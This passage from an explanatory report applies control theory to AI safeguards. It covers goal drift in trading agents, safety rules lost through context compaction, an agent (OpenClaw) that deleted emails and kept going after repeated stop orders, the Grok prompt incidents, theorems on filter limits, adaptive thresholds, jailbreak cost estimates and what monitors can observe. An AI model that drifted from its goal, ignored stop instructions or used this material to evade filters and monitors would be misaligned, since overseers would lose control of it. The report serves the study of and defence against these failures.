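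### Goals and rules in long-running agents

An agent can keep its usual tone and still stop pursuing the goal in its system prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent trades shares for a fictional fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages press it to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and, when the agent has invested its whole budget, equals the share of money in the wrong stocks.

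All the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, but an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from it. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The same situation can arise in a product whenever one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

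A simple test of obedience did not predict these results. When the system prompt and a user message stated opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it inherited the drift. Wording was part of the problem, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. The effect of inherited records also varied when the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

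Training and the system prompt can also conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), comments in the code urged agents to break a rule in their system prompt. The agents were much more likely to do so if the rule went against values such as security and privacy than if it supported them. This can be useful when an operator's instruction is careless, but operators can't assume that a prompt will override what the model learned in training.

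Some rules disappear from the context altogether. When a session grows too long, many agents replace the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that the summary can omit an operator's safety rules without warning. A stronger model helps only if its summaries keep the rules. A more direct remedy is to store the rules separately and copy them back word for word, but this works only for rules stated explicitly.

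Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that compaction had almost no effect on tone, with an average change of −0.03 points across 169 compactions. The two findings are compatible because a model's general manner comes largely from its weights and the kind of text in its context, and compaction changes neither. But a rule specific to one deployment may exist only in the text, so compaction can remove it.

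Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost an instruction in this way in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told. Yue explained in a post that Willison quotes that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop. According to Goldman (2026), Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Weeks of successful tests were a poor guide to how the agent would behave on the real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

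### Long conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI reported a similar weakness in its own product in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, OpenAI said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

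The weights do not change during a conversation, so "degrade" must refer to the effect of training rather than the training itself. OpenAI did not explain the cause. One possible cause, based on experiments by Lu and colleagues, is that long conversations about distress contain more of the messages that move a model away from its usual persona. However, they tested models smaller than ChatGPT's, and the users were simulated.

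OpenAI's response combined better training with more measurement. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before answering. The system has to read the conversation to decide where to send it, so this measure does not rely on finished training alone. The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That figure measures performance on a set of difficult cases, not across all conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further updates to detect risk that emerges over time.

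### Two changes to Grok's prompts

An edit to a system prompt can also change behaviour abruptly for everyone at once. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples, including a question about a baseball player's salary.

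The person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks, published its system prompts and announced a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The checks and published prompts make a bad change less likely, while the team can respond to Grok's behaviour whatever its cause.

The second incident began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when an update accidentally restored old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed three passages: one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", one instructing it to reflect the tone of the post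 it was answering, and one instructing it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

Two of those passages look harmless, and xAI found their effects only through experiments, including removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, argued in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but only tests of the model can establish what its wording does.

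### Low cost, no delay and no oscillation

A corrected system prompt reaches every user as quickly as the faulty ones did in the Grok incidents. Prompts are also easy to write and revise. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, however many conversations follow. Neither measure has to wait for a second system to judge an output. Processing the prompt's tokens takes little time compared with having another model check each response.

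Open-loop measures also cannot oscillate by themselves, because they do not react to their own effects. A fixed instruction can be wrong, but oscillation occurs only when a controller reacts too strongly or too late and then has to correct its own correction. If the controller in the earlier example subtracted 2.5 times the measured value each turn, x would alternate between positive and negative values and move further from zero each time.

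A conversation can still amplify an error because each reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next. Engineers call this positive feedback, in which an output pushes the system further in the same direction. xAI found that the July instructions caused Grok to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech.

Good training also makes closed-loop measures more effective. In the earlier example, if better training cut the harmful responses reaching the output filter from 1,000 a day to 50, five a day would get through instead of 100. This assumes that the filter catches the same share of the remaining cases, which may be harder to recognise.

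### The model's own judgement

One objection is that calling training "open-loop" understates what it can do, because a well-trained model can work out how to act in a situation that nobody anticipated. It can recognise that an innocent-sounding request has a dangerous purpose, or that a rule does not fit the case. The trading experiment gives this view some support, since the newer models resisted 30 steps of pressure without external correction.

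The objection is right about what training can achieve. A trained model is closer to the heating system with an outdoor thermometer than to the heater on a timer, because it responds to its situation. If the model has good judgement, its developers need to foresee fewer cases than they would when writing a fixed list of rules.

A safeguard that relies on the model's own judgement relies on part of the behaviour it is supposed to control. If a conversation moves the model away from its usual persona, it may also change how the model assesses its own replies. A separate classifier makes mistakes too, but they need not occur in the same conversations or for the same reasons.

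An agent can also identify its current goal correctly and still not fully act on it. In a longer version of the trading experiment, the system prompt told agents to favour low-emission companies for 32 steps and then switch to profit. The newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch should have happened. Most of them identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues detected the failure by measuring what was in the portfolio rather than relying on the agent's account of its goal.

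## Fixed filters and alarm thresholds: what can be proved

A text filter is a separate program that judges requests or responses, so it keeps applying the same test even if the model's behaviour drifts. It is also easier to prove things about than a system prompt, because it makes explicit decisions based on numbers. Some theorems limit what any filter can achieve, while others guarantee a filter's error rate under stated conditions.

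### How a text filter decides

A classifier gives the text a score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores for text that looks more harmful. The filter blocks the text if the score is above a threshold that the developer chose before release, and otherwise lets it through. A lower threshold therefore makes the filter stricter.

A designer can prove some things about a filter just from its rules. For example, a filter that blocks every response containing a certain phrase will never let that phrase through. But a response can be harmful without the phrase, or contain it and be harmless. Nobody has a definition of harm precise enough to prove that a filter blocks every harmful response, which is why developers use classifiers.

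The designer of a classifier can make two weaker claims. The designer can list the harms that the classifier is and is not designed to prevent, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. The designer can also report a pair of measured error rates, which hold only for traffic that resembles the test sample.

### The filtering impossibility theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter of a certain common kind can work for every possible model. Its main theorem concerns a powerful language model that nobody has shown to be safe and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter's designer may test prompts on the model while building the filter, but the finished filter does not have full access to the model's internals. The theorem also requires the filter to accept nearly all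 prompts from a varied supply of innocent ones, which excludes filters that block everything.

The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that running many machines in parallel cannot speed up. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, but no one has proved that such puzzles exist.

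Under these assumptions, there is a model and a supply of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no such filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. A filter that accepted 99% of the innocent prompts would accept very nearly the same share of the harmful ones. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would block both kinds at nearly the same rate.

Ball and colleagues consider the difference in speed realistic. If a developer could afford a filter as powerful as the model, they argue, it could train a new model from scratch and use that instead. It would also have to find a way to make the filter itself safe. The theorem does not cover a developer who is willing to run a filter as large as the model, but they also prove versions for slower filters, on different assumptions:

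| What the filter does | What the proof assumes | Which filters it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts to a model that cooperates with the attacker | Standard encryption tools exist | Any that run in a feasible time |
| Blocks responses | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is hard to judge | Any that run in a feasible time, even if slower than the model |
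| Rewrites prompts | A hidden mark in text can survive the rewriting | Efficient ones limited to those kinds of edit |

The result for responses does not depend on a difference in speed, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A reader might not see the harm until somebody carried out the plan.

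The theorem has little bearing on ordinary misuse. It shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The proof is consistent with a filter catching nearly everyone who asks an ordinary model for something dangerous in plain words. It also gives no estimate of how often real filters fail.

Ball and colleagues respond that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a flaw that had seemed contrived. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that any current language model has the weakness described in the theorem.

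They also conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from filters outside the model because intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that covers every model when the filter's designer knows only the model's inputs and outputs. A guarantee for one particular model remains possible, but it would need evidence about how that model works.

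The disagreement matters for proposals to use one AI system to guard another. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check what more active systems do. They accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a system built only to judge might be easier to trust than one built to act, even if both are equally intelligent and cost the same to run.

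### A threshold set once

A filter's designer can still guarantee an error rate by making an assumption about the traffic instead of the model. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for doing this. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold using cases the classifier was not trained on.

Suppose a designer scores 99 harmless requests and sets the threshold at the highest score. A new harmless request is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is 1%. The designer could also use 999 requests and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The chance that a new request ranks in the top ten of 1,000 is again 1%.

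This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A classifier that scored requests at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would miss 99% of harmful requests. The designer could instead calibrate the threshold on harmful requests, which would guarantee the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses the method to control false alarms in a set of 39,935 emails, makes a similar point. The method chooses a threshold before deployment, and someone who already knew the right answers could have chosen the same threshold directly.

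The 1% is also an average over all the samples that the designer might have drawn. With only 99 requests, about one sample in 20 would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 3%. With 999 requests, a rate that high is very unlikely. An average over all traffic also does not guarantee the same rate for each group of users or subjects. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested the standard method on detecting false statements by language models. The method caught roughly the target share, but this share varied more as the mix of cases changed than it did with a method designed for such changes.

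All of this assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. In the example, someone who saw the 100 scores in random order would have only a 1% chance of picking out the new one. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable. If traffic drifts, later cases differ systematically from earlier ones and the assumption fails.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests are spread evenly between 0 and 50, so a threshold of 49.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Users then start to ask more technical questions, all still harmless, and every score rises by 2.5 points. The scores now run from 2.5 to 52.5, so the unchanged filter has a false-alarm rate of 6%.

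*ConformalGuard* gives a general limit on this kind of damage:

false-alarm rate after the shift ≤ α + ε

Here α is the rate the designer aimed for, and ε is the total variation distance between old and new harmless traffic, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example, the largest change is in the probability of a score above 50, which rose from 0 to 5%. So ε is 5% and the limit is 6%, which is the rate the filter reached.

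The formula helps only if someone knows ε, which depends on traffic that has not yet arrived. The same reasoning applies to a miss rate calibrated on harmful requests, but the problem is worse because new harmful requests may look nothing like the old ones. In that case, ε is close to 100% and the limit allows any miss rate. The drop in performance can be large in practice. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the accuracy of a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 types of risk fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard.

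Drift can also make a threshold too strict. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a check on the running costs of AI agents that uses a predicted upper limit meant to hold 90% of the time. When the researchers calibrated the limit on short conversations and applied it to long ones, it held 98.8% of the time, so the check was rejecting work it should have allowed.

The system itself can cause the shift, even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied groups of language models that see one another's answers. Conformal prediction should have included the right answer among its candidates 90% of the time, but this fell to 74% when all the other models gave the same wrong answer. Changing a model's runtime settings can also make the calibration data unrepresentative. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026)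 works out which guarantees still hold after such a change.

A developer can watch for drift and recalibrate, but *ConformalGuard* warns that detecting a shift does not restore the guarantee, and that each recalibration creates a new procedure. The new threshold has a guarantee only for traffic that resembles the sample used to set it.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Recalibration can also happen after every case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for doing this whose long-run guarantee does not need exchangeability:

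a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − err(t))

They devised it for predictions in general, but it can also control a filter's miss rate. In that case a is the target miss rate, t counts the harmful cases, and err(t) is 1 if the filter missed case t and 0 if it caught it. The step size g determines how strongly the filter reacts. The filter's current setting is a(t), and the threshold is placed so that a share a(t) of earlier harmful cases would have scored below it. A lower setting is stricter.

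Suppose the target and the starting value are both 0.01, and g is 0.005. Each miss lowers the setting by 0.00495, and each catch raises it by 0.00005. It takes 99 catches to cancel one miss, so the setting stays level only if the filter misses 1% of harmful cases.

A filter with this rule is closed-loop with respect to its own miss rate. Engineers call this integral control because the setting depends on the running total of past errors. The controller in the earlier drift example used only the latest measurement and left an offset of 0.2. A controller that adds up past errors keeps adjusting its setting until such an offset is gone.

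Gibbs and Candès proved that after T cases the average error differs from the target by no more than

(max(a1, 1 − a1) + g) / (T × g)

where a1 is the starting value. The proof is short. If the setting falls below 0, the filter flags everything, so it can't miss and the setting can only rise. If the setting goes above 1, the filter flags nothing, so it misses every harmful case and the setting can only fall. The setting therefore always stays between −g and 1 + g. This limits the running total of errors, and dividing a limited total by a growing number of cases gives an average that approaches the target.

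With the values above, the limit is 199/T. The average miss rate is within 0.0199 of the target after 10,000 labelled cases and within 0.0002 after a million. Most of that margin allows for a filter that catches more than it needs to. The setting starts at 0.01 and cannot fall below −0.005, a drop of at most 0.015, or three steps of 0.005. The filter can therefore never exceed its target by more than three misses:

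| Labelled harmful cases | Gibbs and Candès's limit on the difference | Most misses possible | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.199 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0199 | 103 | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 10,003 | 1.0003% |

This holds for any classifier and any sequence of cases, including one that an attacker chooses, but the filter can end up raising many false alarms. Suppose attackers find wording that gets past the classifier whenever the filter is not blocking everything. After three misses the setting is −0.00485, so the filter blocks every request, including harmless ones, until it has caught 97 more harmful cases. It then misses one, blocks everything for the next 99 harmful cases, and repeats. The miss rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but hardly anyone can use the product.

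The step size g is a compromise, as in other feedback controllers. If g is too small, the filter behaves almost like a fixed one, and if g is too large, the filter swings between too strict and too lax. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, with a target error rate of 10%. With a target of 1%, the same step is coarse, because a single miss cuts the setting roughly in half.

They tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would vary. They published results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose price movements during the 2008 financial crisis often fell outside the range forecast with a fixed threshold. The adaptive rule performed well on all 12. The four published examples exaggerate how often a fixed threshold fails, but they show that the adaptive rule can work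 well under a severe shift.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani developed the idea further in 2023 with conformal PID control, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controller widely used in industry. The method moves the threshold after each error and adds a correction for accumulated errors. It can also include a feedforward part that forecasts coming scores.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In the *Green SARC* experiment, the adaptive rule with a step size of 0.02 brought the share of cases within the predicted limit from 98.8% back to 90.0%. This shows that the rule can follow drift, though the limit was on costs rather than harm. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* compared its own method with this rule in monitoring prompts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method to limit long-run risk when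 people or AI systems supervise a more capable one. It also lists work from 2025 that applies conformal methods to toxic output and to deciding when a weak AI judge should pass a case to a stronger one.

### What the adaptive guarantee leaves out

Gibbs and Candès's rule needs the correct answer after every prediction. For share prices, that answer is available every day, but for a filter, someone has to establish whether each request was harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 10,000 harmful cases means reviewing about ten million requests. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* notes that human labels may be costly to obtain during deployment.

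The method would fail if reviewers checked only the flagged requests, although this would take much less work. Every miss is a request that the filter passed, so err(t) would always be 0 and the filter would gradually become more lenient. After 1,000 catches, the setting would have risen from 0.01 to 0.06. Reviewers who overlook harmful requests cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If they recognise every harmful request that the filter caught but only half of those it missed, the true miss rate settles at about 2% instead of 1%.

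Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee for this reason. Suppose the filter catches 1,000 crude attempts in a row, and the setting rises to 0.06. If the attempts then become more sophisticated, the filter can miss 13 in a row before it starts to block everything. The overall miss rate would be about 1.3%, still within the proven limit, even though the filter missed all 13 of the sophisticated attempts before that point.

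A low average failure rate is useful when each failure does limited damage. For a spam filter, 10,000 misses among a million messages would be a nuisance. If a single miss could help someone build a biological weapon, adjusting the threshold afterward would be too late to prevent the harm. A developer facing that kind of risk might prefer a fixed, very strict threshold and accept the false alarms, as Anthropic did with the "safety margin" for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

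### How much effort a bypass takes

Nobody can prove that a deployed filter will stop every harmful request, so testers measure how hard the filter is to get past. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work across many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found one for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

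The effort needed to jailbreak a model had risen sharply in biological misuse, the best-defended area. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, but experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new jailbreak for a model released six months later. AISI attributes the progress to additional layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

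Comparing two models is not enough to establish a general trend, and AISI found uneven progress. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and protection was usually weaker outside biology. Models with publicly available weights were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cautions that these controlled tests do not measure real-world risk.

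More capable models were not much harder to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI says a more capable system may be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation. This gap between the system and its monitor is a practical counterpart to the difference in computing power in Ball and colleagues' theorem, though a developer can reduce it by using a stronger monitor.

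Later tests suggest that differences between developers persist. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

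Such estimates depend on how well the testers searched. A figure of $14,000 means that FAR.AI found nothing cheaper, and a better method could suddenly lower it. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The company is still running tests now that the model is in use.

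## What a monitor can see and how much that is worth

OpenAI's search for jailbreaks works because a tester can check whether each attempt succeeded. In ordinary use, a monitor has to infer whether a jailbreak succeeded from whatever signals it receives. Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows how it works can determine its state from measurements taken over time.

Suppose a sensor reports a car's position every second. Consecutive readings of 100 and 120 metres show that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. But if the sensor reported only speed, we could not work out the car's position, because two cars five kilometres apart and moving at the same speed would give identical readings however long they drove.

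The idea of observability suggests a useful test, even though nobody can prove that a language model is observable. The test is whether two situations that call for different responses can produce the same readings. In the branch-deletion case they can, because a user who wants to delete only local copies and a user who wants to delete the shared ones might both type "clean up old branches". Asking the user could separate the two cases because the answer is a new measurement, whereas a better classifier would still be reading the same words.

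UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the related term monitorability for how well someone can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on what the monitor is looking for. For example, an unauthorised command appears in a log of commands, but an unsanctioned strategy may not be visible in any single entry.

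### The available signals

Prompts and responses are the easiest signals to collect. If the possible harm is the text itself, such as instructions for a weapon, a monitor can measure it directly by reading the response. It can learn much less from the text about who is asking and why, and an agent's text may be an incomplete account of its actions.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much computation in a single step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, as a person does on scrap paper. The text is informative because the model can't solve the harder problem without it.

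*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required (coverage). Neither measure establishes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that all have to hold. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold 77% of the time.

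A monitor can read a model's internal activations whether or not the model writes anything down. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute, screens the activations in all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues found that companies were starting to use simple probes, but that more advanced ways of reading activations were not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

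Actions matter most when an agent can change files or send messages. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as minimum oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting a company's backups would be incriminating, but a subtle flaw in code could be an honest mistake. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same report, adds messages between agents as a source of evidence. Monitors can read these messages because agents currently communicate in text.

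An outside company can monitor only what it can access, which usually includes a model's answers but not its activations, and may not include its full reasoning. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the interface customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

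### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, because each request can look harmless on its own. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes one such operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

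Combining weak evidence can make abuse much easier to detect. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of requests from ordinary accounts and 5% of requests from abusive ones. A single flag is poor evidence of abuse. But if reviewers look at 200 requests from each account and investigate accounts with seven or more flags, they will catch about 88% of abusive accounts and investigate only 0.4% of ordinary ones. This assumes that the flags are independent and that each abuser uses only one account.

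Finding patterns across conversations requires someone to store them. Some businesses have contracts under which Anthropic retains nothing, so its older safeguards for them examined each request separately. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public testing in November 2026, stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems look for patterns across them and send the customer's security team a report that contains neither prompts nor responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. This protects privacy but leaves the customer to investigate, and a customer who is the abuser has little reason to do so.

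### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Information theory puts a number on how much a sensor can contribute. It measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. For an event with probability p, the formula is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If 1% of requests are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful is 0.081 bits. The figure is small because always guessing "harmless" would be right 99% of the time.

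Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what feedback can add:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller chooses after reading its sensor. ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty about the state that feedback removes, and ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop policy can remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and action, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It cannot exceed the information in the sensor's reading. If the reading is independent of the state, I(X;C) is zero and feedback can remove no more uncertainty than the best open-loop policy.

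In the simplest example, the state is 0 or 1 and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it, like a person with a coin hidden under a cup. Without looking, the person cannot raise the chance of heads above 50%. Looking supplies 1 bit of information, which is enough to guarantee heads. If the person could also swap the coin for one already showing heads, they would not need to look, and ΔH(open) would be 1 bit.

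Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole whose total entropy stays constant. A shorter argument reaches the same limit by grouping cases according to the action the controller chose. The average uncertainty within a group is H(X) − I(X;C), because the controller has already used the sensor's information to choose the action. Every case in a group receives the same action, so control within the group is open-loop and removes at most ΔH(open). Recombining the groups cannot reduce the uncertainty. The argument requires ΔH(open) to be the maximum over all starting mixtures of cases, because the mixture in each group differs from that of the whole.

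The theorem requires no equations for the particular system, so it applies to language models, unlike most of control theory. But it gives only an upper limit, and a badly designed safeguard can fall far short of it. It also covers only one round of measuring and acting. The longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* leaves to future work the study of controllers that remember, learn or adapt.

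### What half the information buys

Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Switching between answering and refusing a request reverses whether it is treated correctly, so this is the same problem as the coin under the cup. Answering everything is wrong for 1% of requests, and refusing everything is wrong for 99%. Both policies leave 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a given request was treated correctly, so ΔH(open) is zero.

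Now add a monitor that catches 78% of harmful requests and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 78 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. A flagged request is harmful 44% of the time, which is close to a coin toss and leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Of the 9,823 requests that pass, 22 are harmful, which leaves 0.023 bits for each. The average is:

0.0177 × 0.99 + 0.9823 × 0.023 = 0.040 bits

The monitor therefore supplies 0.081 − 0.040 = 0.041 bits, about half of what a perfect monitor would. A monitor that caught only 57% of harmful requests but never raised a false alarm would supply the same amount. If the product refuses whatever its monitor flags, the results are:

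| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Information supplied (bits) | Uncertainty left about treatment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,900 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Monitor with 78% caught, 1% false alarms | 22 | 99 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Monitor with 57% caught, no false alarms | 43 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

By the theorem, neither monitor can bring the uncertainty below 0.040 bits. The 57% monitor reaches that limit. The 78% monitor leaves more uncertainty than having no monitor, because 121 requests are handled wrongly instead of 100. But the 78% monitor lets through about half as many harmful requests as the 57% monitor, so it is the safer choice if answering a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one.

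Reducing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because entropy depends only on how likely each outcome is, not on how harmful it is. In entropy terms, refusing a homework question and answering a question about nerve agents count as equal mistakes. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. The bound is most useful as a warning against improving a loop's actuator when the sensor is the limiting part.

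### How Claude assesses its own conversations

The rates of 78% and 1% come from a monitor that Anthropic already uses, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation that follows, according to a Chinese news report (AI寒武纪, 2026, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*).

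Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so the assessment needs only the short instruction and a few words of output. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. AI寒武纪 puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those the classifier ranked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss isn't counted as an error. The 0.041 bits in the example therefore measure the monitor's information about the stronger classifier's labels, not about harm itself.

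Larger models assess themselves more accurately. AI寒武纪 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with a 1% false alarm rate. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and found that Claude detected them nearly as well. A classifier that had only memorised known kinds of misuse would have done much worse, so this is good evidence that the monitor draws on the model's general understanding.

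Every night, the system groups flags from the assessments by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to Anthropic's safety team. In control terms, the loop closes at the level of the account, after the flagged conversation has finished. Grouping also deals with false alarms, because harmless flags should rarely accumulate on a single account. Anthropic doesn't use the assessments to block replies. When it tested them for that purpose, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a visible block lets an attacker see which attempt failed.

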